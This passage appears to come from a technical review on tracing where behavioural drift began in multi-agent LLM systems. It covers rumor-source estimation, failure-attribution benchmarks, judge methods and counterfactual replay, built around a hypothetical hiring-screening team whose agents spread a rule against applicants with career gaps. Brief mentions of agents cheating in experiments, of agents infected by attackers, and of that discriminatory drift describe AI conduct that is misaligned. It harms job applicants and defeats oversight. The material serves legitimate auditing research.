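If the company had kept only what its agents wrote, the investigator would have n7 from day 1, r3 from day 2 and the four onset dates, but not page p, which no agent wrote. r3 openly gives a reason for rejecting people with gaps. B wrote it on the day B changed, and the others changed later. Without knowing that B had read n7 first, most investigators would probably conclude that the drift started with B.

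Permissions and times can still rule out some explanations. If C had no access to the folder that held n7, it can't have read the note there. But when all the agents can open everything, every earlier item remains a possible source. Distinctive copied wording can add a few firmer links.

A language model can also guess the links. *ASCon* (2026) gives a model the log and asks it to list which steps depend on which earlier ones and which agents passed information to one another. Hua and colleagues, in their study of the leaked merger, had a model turn the transcripts into short statements of who did what to whom. Users could click on a sentence in a summary to see the text behind it, which makes it easy to check that someone made a statement, but not that another agent read it. Guessed links should therefore have a different label in the graph from recorded ones.

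The graph also has to show where sources are missing. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records which earlier tool results supplied each value that an agent passes to a tool. If it can't find a value's source in the log, it labels the source "unknown" and treats it as hostile. An investigator doesn't need to assume hostility, but should keep the unknown source as a possible origin, because dropping it would make the last agent on the recorded path seem to have started the behavior.

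### Guessing the source from a snapshot

An investigator with even less information might know only which agents have changed and which are in contact. In *Rumors in a Network*, Shah and Zaman (2009) asked how well anyone could find the source of a rumor from such a snapshot. They assumed that the rumor started with one person and passed between neighbors at random times, and that nobody who heard it forgot it.

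Their method counts the orders in which the rumor could have reached everyone from each possible source. Take a network without loops (a *tree*) in which *n* agents have changed. For a possible source *v*, imagine the tree hanging from *v*, and let T(u) be the number of affected agents in the branch that starts at agent *u*, including *u*. The score, called *rumor centrality*, is

R(v) = n! / (product of T(u) over all affected agents u).

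There are n! ways to order the agents. Each agent *u* must come before the other agents in its branch, which is true of only one in every T(u) orders, so the formula divides n! by T(u) for each agent.

For five affected agents in a line, the scores are:

| Supposed source | Branch sizes | R |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Second | 5, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
| Third | 5, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 6 |
| Fourth | 5, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
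| Fifth | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

If the line continues in both directions, each of the 16 possible orders is equally likely. The middle agent is therefore the best guess, and it is the source in 6 of the 16 orders, or 37.5% of the time.

Larger outbreaks on a line are harder to trace. With 101 affected agents, the middle one is the source only about 8% of the time, and Shah and Zaman proved that the chance falls toward zero as the rumor spreads. The chance is better in branching networks. If every agent has exactly three neighbors, it settles at 1 in 4, and with any larger fixed number of neighbors it settles at no more than 1 in 2. In some trees that grow more slowly and evenly, the chance approaches 100%. For networks with loops, Shah and Zaman build a tree from the shortest paths from each possible source and score that tree. In simulations on several types of network, including maps of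 the internet and the US power grid, the method found the source or a node within a few steps of it.

Getting within a few steps of the source doesn't help in a team of four. The method also needs some agents that the behavior hasn't reached. If the five agents in the line were the whole system and all of them had changed, there would be almost nothing to show where the behavior began, and the best guess would be right about 1 time in 5. The company has the same problem because all four of its screening agents have changed.

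Applying the formula anyway gives a misleading answer. If every agent can read the shared memory, each is in contact with all the others, and all four score 6. If the investigator knew which agents had read one another's work, B would score 6, A and D 3 each, and C 2. B scores highest because it is in contact with every other agent, although it got the behavior from A. Shah and Zaman found a similar bias in a five-node example, where the hub scored four times as high as one of its neighbors but was only twice as likely to be the source. They correct for this by also accounting for how many neighbors each node has.

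Agent systems break most of the method's other assumptions too:

- **One source.** In Vaid's teams, several agents began to cheat independently.
- **Two-way contact.** C reads B's notes, but B may never read C's.
- **Similar, independent delays.** A note in shared memory can reach every agent at once, or wait for days until someone opens it.
- **No recovery.** An agent can lose the behavior when the software clears its context.
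- **Spread only between neighbors.** A web page or a new prompt can reach many agents directly.

The last assumption is the most dangerous one to ignore. The formula always gives the highest score to some agent, or to several in a tie, even when a shared cause changed all the agents and the drift never spread between them.

Knowing more about contacts makes it more likely that the source will be found. *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks* (Cincera Brack, Sterchi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods on eight networks in which the times of contacts are known. The two strongest overall were belief propagation, which passes probabilities along the contacts, and a neural network designed for graphs. A third method did well when the researchers hid part of the data but was mediocre otherwise. A company that logs when each agent opened the shared memory, but not which notes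 it read, would have similar data, though agents don't behave like people catching a disease.

The closest work on language-model agents is *INFA-Guard* (2026), which uses neural networks to examine the graph of messages at each turn of a conversation. It estimates separately the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that another agent has infected it. It is designed to stop attacks in progress, but an investigator needs a similar distinction between attackers and infected agents. It would fit the screening company poorly, because A was not an attacker and only repeated a claim from a web page.

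## Using language models to name the responsible agent

Reading logs by hand is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Researchers have so far tried to automate this work with *automated failure attribution*, which uses a language model as the judge. Judges often identify the right agent but are much less reliable at identifying the step where the error occurred.

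### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures on Who&When, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and decides whether it contains the mistake. The procedure stops at the first "yes".
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

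The best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, but no single procedure achieved both. The first figure comes from reading all at once and the second from going step by step. Both also average over two very different sets of runs, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. One set has 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, with about 9 steps each. The other has 58 runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built system, with about 52 steps each. Without the correct answer, the scores were:

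| Procedure | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues put the chance of guessing the right step in a short run at 19%, which would make all three procedures worse than guessing. That figure looks too high for runs of about nine steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated 12% in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, so the procedures probably did slightly better than guessing.

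Long logs are harder partly because small errors add up. Suppose a judge checking one step at a time wrongly flags 3% of sound steps. If the real mistake is at step 31, the judge has a 40% chance of reaching it without a false alarm (0.97³⁰). Binary search needs about six decisions for a log of 50 steps, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right 26% of the time. In the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures found almost none of the labelled steps.

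Zhang and colleagues got slightly better results by combining two procedures. The judge first named an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps one by one. This method found 12% of the steps in the long runs but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading.

### What the judge needs to see

Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark to test how much a fuller record helps. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed: 85 by Captain-Agent (which assembles a team for each task), 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, so the benchmark treats its planning, editing and other functions as separate components. A program between the agents and their model recorded every request and reply. The three experts mentioned earlier supplied the labels.

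The main judge, again GPT-4o, could look up the input and output of any step before answering. With the full trace and the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record while still giving the judge the answer:

| What the judge saw | Agent | Step |
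|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (such as prompts, tools and code) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The agents' inputs matter more than the metadata, and both matter more for identifying the responsible step than for identifying the responsible agent. An agent's role often makes it a plausible candidate, but whether a particular step was a mistake depends on the information the agent had at the time.

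Who&When contains only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures, about 39 of 184, cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. In those cases the judge's answer is partly a guess, and the experts' labels may be too.

Even with full traces, the judge had trouble finding early mistakes in one of the systems, Magentic-One. It found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. An early mistake, such as a bad division of the task, may cause no visible trouble until much later. Missing early mistakes is a serious weakness when tracing a drift, because the drift is likely to have started early in the log.

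### Graphs, error paths and trained judges

Later methods give the judge a more structured procedure. *DCFA* starts by listing small deviations, such as an incomplete search result. It then links an earlier step to a later one if the judge rates the earlier step as both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The judge picks a first suspect from the resulting graph.

*DCFA* next examines the suspect's neighbors in the graph. The judge imagines correcting the first *i* steps of the run and predicts the new outcome. Let S(i) be the similarity between that outcome and the correct answer. The benefit of correcting step *i* is

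ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

The search moves along the graph to the neighbor with the largest positive benefit. The calculation uses only imagined corrections, without rerunning anything, and requires a correct answer for comparison. The method takes about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per log, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for reading the log all at once.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that traces how an error moves through a run. EMFA finds the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the information that step used. It then works forward, marking where a deviation enters, is passed on, changes or is corrected. A second search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Together the searches produce up to four candidates,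 and the judge decides which repair would have prevented the failure.

*AgenTracer* (2025) instead trains a language model to identify the responsible agent. The training data come from replaying failed runs and planting faults in runs, so no person has to label them. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger commercial models on Who&When.

These step scores on Who&When put the gains in perspective:

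| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Small ranking program without a language model | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| Always the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Always the first step (short runs) or last step (long runs) | 15.9% | 12.1% |

The ranking program and the longest-step rule come from *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026). The program uses easily computed clues, such as a step's position, length and novelty, and took seconds to train. It did about as well as AgenTracer, but the comparison favors the ranking program because it learned from other runs in Who&When itself. On the long runs, AgenTracer barely beat the rule of always naming the longest step.

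Small differences between methods mean little on so few runs. On the long runs, EMFA got 19 answers right and the previous best method got 17. Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce four published methods, including AgenTracer and GraphTracer, and couldn't match the reported scores.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each found about 40% of the steps in the short runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-4o. This may be because the researchers developed EMFA's prompts and rules with GPT-4o.

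### A larger benchmark with planted errors

Who&When Pro, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2026, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, and 6,257 of the runs contain only text. According to *ReCast* (2026), a paper on another attribution method, Liu and colleagues planted an error at a known step in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The benchmark therefore doesn't rely on experts to judge afterward where the error occurred.

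*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested newer judges on 311 of these runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based household game. GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 51% with the benchmark's own prompt, which also asks for the type of error. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 60.7% of the first faulty turns and GPT-4.1 found 50.3%. These scores are much higher than most on Who&When, possibly because planted errors are easier to recognize.

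Xu and Gao found that a simple word-counting program, given each step on its own, identified the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to put away before finding it. Only an earlier step shows that the book is still missing, so the program couldn't have checked the claim. It relied on the error's wording, giving the most weight to common words such as "already" and "now".

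The way errors were planted in ALFAgent also gives away the answer, because the steps after the planted error contain no written reasoning. The last step with reasoning is the right answer in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points. Real logs have no planted errors, so a judge trained this way could score almost perfectly on the benchmark and still be useless in an investigation.

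*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on the benchmark's 1,750 multi-agent text runs and leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are almost perfect. Judging by the counts, the excluded runs come from ALFAgent, smolagents and MathChat. Xu and Gao's word counter also found 95% of the errors in smolagents, and always naming the last step was right in 79% of MathChat's runs, so at least some of the near-perfect scores could come from shortcuts. Guo and colleagues removed metadata showing where the errors were planted before testing *BLADE*, but that doesn't remove clues in the wording.

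### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67% to 96% of runs. They tested the rule on three sets of runs they produced with τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers. The result doesn't hold for attribution benchmarks in general, since the same rule is right 12% of the time on the long runs in Who&When.

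The rule did so well because of how the researchers labelled the failures. Most of the agents gave up while the goal was still within reach, for example by handing the customer to a human. No step had made success impossible, so the researchers by convention marked the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step, as the decisive one. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%), and on those the rule did little better than chance.

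GPT-4o scored below the rule because it tended to choose an earlier root cause. When the researchers told another judge, a Mistral model, to treat giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Its first score had understated how well it could analyze the runs, because it had been using a different definition of the decisive step. For tracing the origin of a drift, the earlier root cause may well be the more useful answer.

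Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting the *lift*, which is

L = accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the best rule that uses only position.

EMFA's lift is 34 percentage points on the short runs and 21 on the long ones. AgenTracer's lift on the long runs is about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 21, so it may have no advantage there. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results on Who&When, and six clearly beat the best position rule. So some methods have real skill, but a raw score doesn't show how much.

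### Why a correct label may not name the origin

A label records someone's decision about which of several mistakes to blame. In TRAIL, a benchmark that marks every error, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one error, and the average is about four. A judge is still counted as wrong if it names a different step that is as reasonable as the labeled one.

An example in *DCFA* shows how this can mislead someone looking for an origin. Three agents had to find the character missing from a short program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's commands. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 an assistant invented an answer based on them. *DCFA* attributes the failure to step 12 because correcting that step would help most, even though the bad information entered at step 8.

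EMFA marks both the source of an error's path and the decisive error before giving its final answer, because, as Liao and colleagues note, the two need not be the same. For tracing a drift, the marked source is probably more useful than the final answer. *DCFA* warns against using its output as an automated judgment of accountability.

### Why these methods can miss a slow drift

A drift may never produce a failed run for a judge to examine. In the screening company, each rejection of an applicant with a career gap may look reasonable on its own, and there is no correct answer to give the judge.

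Even after someone notices that rejections have become more common, a single run is poor evidence of which agent caused the drift. Agent B rejected 12 applicants with gaps on day 2, compared with its usual 4, so about a third of those rejections would probably have happened anyway. A judge that receives any one of the 12 will still name an agent, though that agent may have nothing to do with the drift.

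The origin can also lie outside the run. A judge reading C's work on day 3 would find B's explanation, r3, in the context, but not the web page that A read on day 1, unless the investigator added the earlier logs. Adding them makes the log much longer, which lowers accuracy. A's note might not look like a mistake either, since its advice about retention sounds ordinary.

Existing benchmarks test parts of this problem. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes failures with a single source, failures that pass along a chain, and failures with several causes. *POIROT* (2026) describes tests in which a method's answer counts only if it names every component where the fault originated and no others. Aegis-Bench, which *ASCon* uses, has more than 9,000 runs from six systems, and several agents may be at fault in one run.

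The choice of scoring measure matters a lot when several agents are at fault. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent, using 600 conversations from Aegis. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations, and the rule did in 1.5%. After a behavior has spread, nearly every agent shows it, so a tool that blamed them all could score well on the partial-credit measure without helping to find the origin.

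None of these benchmarks tests whether a method can find the agent that started a habit that then spread over many runs. Experiments such as Vaid's could supply the data, because the researchers know which agent they planted. A useful test would hide that agent's identity from the method. It would also include cases where a shared instruction caused the drift, to check whether the method correctly answers "no agent."

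### Ranking suspects for testing

A judge that is right a third of the time can still save a lot of work by ranking which agents to test first, though it can't settle which one started a drift. Suppose there are 20 suspects and testing each takes 50 replays, or 1,000 in total. If the judge puts the true origin among its top five in 80% of cases, those cases need at most 250 replays, and the average is at most 400 (0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 1,000).

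Cha and colleagues designed their main program for this purpose. It learns from past replays to predict which events would change a run most if removed. On kinds of traces it hadn't seen in training, its top five included 93% of the events that replay ranked highest. Random choice included 45%, so the task was easier than it sounds. Most of the traces came from adapted question-answering datasets, and events in real systems may be harder to rank.

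An approximate location can also help. On the long runs in Who&When, GPT-4o identified the exact step about 4% of the time when given the whole log at once, but it came within five steps 43% of the time. An investigator could closely read the steps around the model's answer and choose items to test from among them.

Judges are also more useful over many runs than on one. In the long runs, all three procedures that Zhang and colleagues tested picked the same agent most often, as did the experts. But an agent that acts more often will tend to be blamed more often. A better method is to have the judge read a random sample of runs from before and after the onset, without telling it which are which. If it names B equally often in both periods, the reason is probably B's role and not the drift. The judge should also be allowed to answer that no agent was responsible. Its written reasons need to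 be checked against the log, because the AI analysts in the METR inquiry sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

In the screening company, a judge might rank r3 first, making B the main suspect. But if fresh copies of B stop writing such explanations when they no longer read A's note, the replay points to the note instead, regardless of where the judge ranked it.

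## Testing a suspected origin by replay

The log shows that agent B read note n7 before it began rejecting more applicants with career gaps, and a judge might rank the note as the likely cause. But neither shows what B would have done without the note. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank the evidence for what a step contributed to a result. The weakest is a sign that tends to accompany the result. A record of which information fed into which step is better, and the strongest is *counterfactual replay*, in which someone restores a run to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets it continue.

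The *effect* of a carrier is the difference between two rates:

effect = (rate of the behavior with the carrier in the context) − (rate without it),

with everything else restored to the same state in both cases. To measure the effect of n7 on B, the investigator can follow these steps:

1. Restore B to the morning of day 2, just before it read the note, with the same instructions, memory, model and settings.
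2. Replace n7 with a neutral note.
3. Let B continue, and record whether it rejects the applicant.
4. Repeat this many times from the same starting point, because the model's output varies.
5. Run the same number of *placebo replays*, which restore and continue B in the same way but leave n7 in place.
6. Subtract the rate without n7 from the rate with it.

All of this assumes that B really does return to its earlier state, which needs a check of its own.

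Suppose the investigator has two fresh copies of B review each of 100 applications with career gaps, one copy with n7 and the other with the neutral note. The copies with n7 reject 30 applicants and the others reject 12. The estimated increase in the rejection rate is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 29, so n7 almost certainly made B reject more people. With the neutral note, B's 12% rejection rate is close to its usual 10%, so n7 may explain nearly all of the change.

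### Why the log is a poor control

Changed runs need to be compared with placebo replays, not just the original log, because a rerun can turn out differently even if nobody changes anything. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks and restarted each task from the beginning up to three times. This alone turned 6.9% of the failures into successes. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of these failed at least once.

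A rerun can also produce the right answer while the original fault remains. In one task, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and they never found the weather records. In one rerun they correctly answered 30%, but admitted that they had relied on general weather patterns. If someone had edited a message before that rerun, the edit would have appeared to fix the fault.

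Investigators also tend to choose runs that look bad. B's 12 rejections on day 2 attracted attention because the number was high, and some of them may have been due to chance. If so, repeating the day would tend to produce fewer rejections even with n7 in place. Placebo replays show how many rejections to expect when n7 is kept.

### Subtracting the placebo rate

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses placebo replays to score how well language models diagnose failures. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop, and a program checked the result. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that were unlikely to disappear on a rerun. In each case, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded at most once in five replays from just before its first irreversible action.

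Thirteen models read each failed run, knowing that it had failed, and named one step and one replacement action. The software restored the shop to the moment before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent finish the task. It did this five times, then did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

(successes with the new action) / 5 − (successes with the original action) / 5.

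The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking doesn't show which model an investigator should use. The ranking also depends on the settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with +32.3 points but scored +47.4 when it could reason for longer.

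When the software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there as a placebo, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of runs. A method that chose steps at random would therefore seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures if the placebo result were not subtracted. After the subtraction, the random method scored −0.6 points.

In one of the 62 runs, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. The models suggested several repairs, including these:

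| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Five runs are too few to judge a single suspect, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. The averages over 62 failures are much more reliable.

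The table also shows that changing either of two different steps can repair a run, so a successful repair doesn't identify where the trouble began. In the screening company, C might return to normal if the investigator removes B's explanation, r3. This would show that r3 carried the behavior to C, but the investigator would still have to test what led B to write r3.

Agreement between models is not a substitute for replay. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models favored. That was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

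### Four ways to change what an agent saw

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame an agent's behavior on something in its history without a test of this kind. They name four kinds of change, which the screening company could use as follows:

| Kind of change | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
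| Repair the history | Correct n7 so that it no longer treats gaps as a risk | Would a correct note have prevented the change? |
| Reassign the text to another source | Keep the words of n7 but present them as B's own earlier note | Does it matter who seems to have written it? |
| Substitute neutral text of equal length | Replace n7 with a note about booking interviews | Does it matter what the note says? |
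| Insert an error | Give n7 to B on day 1, before its behavior changed | Is the note enough to start the behavior? |

A repaired note can add a new influence as well as remove the bad one. If the corrected version of n7 tells B to disregard gaps, B may reject fewer applicants than it did before the drift, which would make the effect of n7 look too large. *The Memory Curse*, an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, replaced most of the history of an 80-round game with invented records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Some of that rise may have come from the good example in the new records rather than from the loss of the old ones.

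Neutral text is therefore usually the best choice for measuring an effect. It should be as long as the original because context length can also affect behavior. If the investigator deleted a long note instead, B's rate might fall only because the context was shorter.

Models can respond very differently to the same text depending on its apparent source. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also discussed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, presented models with wrong claims from their own reasoning, word for word, as if they came from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning. A replay that pastes n7 into B's instructions may therefore give a different result from one that puts it back in the shared memory under A's name.

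Changing the text an agent sees doesn't undo earlier changes to its files. In *ChainSWE*, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they received a correct copy of the code at each stage, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier work. If the investigator repairs an agent's history but leaves the damaged files in place, the agent faces a combination that would never have occurred, and the replay shows only the direct effect of what the agent read. To measure the full effect, the investigator has to restart from before the error so that the files can also develop differently.

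A removed carrier, or the idea in it, can also reappear during the replay. If the investigator takes n7 out of B's context but leaves it in the shared memory, B may open it again. B might also come up with the same idea without access to the note. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often do this when someone removes a sentence from their reasoning, and it counts how many removals it takes before the idea stops reappearing. An investigator should search each replay for the removed idea. If B keeps coming up with it without reading n7, the note wasn't necessary for the drift.

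### Editing a message or redrawing a decision

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process for teams with an *orchestrator*, an agent that plans the work and instructs the others. A language model splits the log wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, because each plan can fail for its own reason. For each part, the model identifies a suspected mistake and writes a corrected plan or instruction. The software then restores the system to the step with the suspected mistake, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue, repeating this replay for a total of three runs.

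Ma and colleagues tried *DoVer* on failed runs from Magentic-One, which worked on web research tasks from the AssistantBench and GAIA benchmarks, and from a team of agents that worked on school mathematics problems from the GSMPlus dataset. After a correction, the agents succeeded in 17.6% of runs on the harder research tasks, 27.5% on the easier ones and 49.0% on the mathematics problems.

*DoVer* also reports whether each suspicion was right. It counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs but got little or no closer to success. Of the 99 suspicions in the harder GAIA tasks, 16% were confirmed, 5% were partly confirmed, 21% were refuted, and 58% were inconclusive.

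In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The corrected instruction told the agent to open it, but the agent had already done so, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the correction told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, which its tools didn't allow. Investigators of a drift should also separate refuted from inconclusive replays. If B never opened the neutral note, or the software cut it from B's context, the replay is inconclusive about n7.

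*DoVer*'s test doesn't subtract a placebo rate, so it can confirm corrections that have no effect. If a plain rerun succeeds 27.7% of the time, as it did from random steps in the simulated shop, such a correction would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least twice in three runs and counting as confirmed. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a looser rule, which holds a step responsible if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success. At the same rate of chance success, five useless corrections would have an 80% chance of producing at least one success.

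*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that can test a decision without a proposed correction. It can replace an action, a tool's result, the earlier context or the model, but its main method is to *redraw* a decision. The tool keeps everything before a step, has the same model decide again and lets the run continue, repeating this many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original decision contributed to it.

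Redrawing one step also redraws every step after it, which can make a harmless step look important. Suppose a customer service agent looks up an order and then decides to pay a refund it shouldn't. Redrawing the lookup may prevent the refund only because the agent then makes the refund decision again. Shah therefore chooses the last step at which redrawing still has a measurable effect, and calls it the point of commitment.

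For a drift, the point of commitment may come long after the origin. Adding runs can also move it by revealing a small effect at a later step. Shah checked the method only on simple simulated processes with known answers. In one, the tool correctly identified the middle of three steps as the one that decided the outcome. This shows that the calculation works, but not how well it would do on a long log from real agents.

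### When either of two carriers is enough

D had read both n7 and r3 before it changed. The investigator gives 100 applications to copies of D under each of four conditions:

| In D's context | Rejections out of 100 |
|---|---|
| n7 and r3 | 33 |
| r3 only | 31 |
| n7 only | 32 |
| Neither | 11 |

Removing n7 lowers the count by 2 and removing r3 lowers it by 1, both of which could easily be chance. Removing both lowers the count by 22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 33. The two texts are *redundant*, meaning either alone is enough to cause the change.

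In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) look for every *minimal repair set*, a group of changes that together repair a run when no smaller part of the group would. D has one such set, {n7, r3}, because the investigator has to remove both. If D had changed only after reading the two together, removing either would have been enough, so there would be two sets, {n7} and {r3}.

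The method starts with the graph of which messages fed into which steps and drops any message that couldn't have reached the failure. It replays the run with each remaining message corrected on its own, then with pairs corrected together. To save work, it skips any pair in which correcting one message alone prevented the failure, and tries only pairs whose messages came from different agents, didn't influence each other and came together at a later step.

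With *m* messages left, *p* pairs to try and *r* runs of each, the cost is

r × (1 + m + p)

runs, where the 1 stands for the run with no correction. Testing every message and every pair among all *n* messages takes r × (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2).

On 90 small simulated workflows, the method found all the minimal repair sets. It used an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for testing everything. Correcting one message at a time took an average of 10.7 replays but missed every case that needed two corrections. Li and colleagues also tested four agents running on a small Qwen model, which solved 24 arithmetic tasks. The method again found every minimal repair set, using 10 model calls per task instead of 21.

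The method would not have worked for D, however. B wrote r3 after reading n7, and the method never tries a pair of texts in which one influenced the other. It returned no answer for any of the 30 such cases that Li and colleagues included. These cases are probably common in a drift, because the behavior passes from one text to the next. The method also depends on a complete graph. When the researchers hid 10% of the links, it found the full answer in only about 55% of cases.

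Another approach is to divide the effect between the carriers. The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it is a way to share a group's winnings among its members. To calculate it, one adds the carriers to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each raises the rate when it arrives. For D there are two orders:

| Order | Increase from n7 | Increase from r3 |
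|---|---|---|
| n7, then r3 | 32 − 11 = 21 | 33 − 32 = 1 |
| r3, then n7 | 33 − 31 = 2 | 31 − 11 = 20 |
| Average | 11.5 | 10.5 |

The two values add up to 22 points, the full effect of both texts, but an investigator can't tell from them that either text alone was enough. Suppose D had rejected 11 applicants with neither text, 11 with only one of them and 33 with both. The Shapley values would both be 11, almost the same as before, even though neither text would have any effect alone. An investigator should therefore report the four rejection rates as well.

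Shapley values also take many replays to calculate exactly, because the calculation needs the rate for every possible combination of carriers, and the number of combinations doubles with each new carrier. In the simulated workflows that Li and colleagues used, an exact calculation took an average of 3,285 replays. Shah's tool needs fewer because it tries only a random sample of orders. In a simulated process that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the tool gave the two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each.

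A simpler way to find redundant carriers is to replace all the suspected texts with neutral ones, then put them back one at a time. D's rate would rise from 11% to about 31% with either text, which would show that each is enough on its own. This test misses carriers that work only in combination, but removing texts one at a time from the full context finds those if they have no substitutes. Together, the two tests cover most simple cases.

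### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For 30% and 10%, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.04, or about 59. Smaller differences cost much more. Telling 15% from 10% takes about 680 runs in each group.

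Suppose the investigator has twelve suspected texts, all in the context of one agent. One group of placebo replays can serve as the control for all twelve, which makes 13 groups and 767 runs. Suspects in other agents, or at other points in the run, need placebo replays of their own. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical:

| Test | Groups | Runs, at 59 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each text alone | 13 | 767 |
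| Also remove every pair | 79 | 4,661 |
| Every combination (exact Shapley values) | 4,096 | 241,664 |

The Bonferroni correction for twelve tests raises the number of runs to about 104 per group, or 1,352 in all. It may take fewer runs to do a small first round and then repeat the test, with new runs, on the few texts that seem to matter.

Each run takes less compute if it starts shortly before the behavior appears. *ReplayRCA* used 6,258 continuations, including pilot tests, but they averaged only about six steps each. For the screening company, one decision shows whether a copy of B rejects an applicant, so 767 runs could require as few as 767 decisions.

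### Going back to page p

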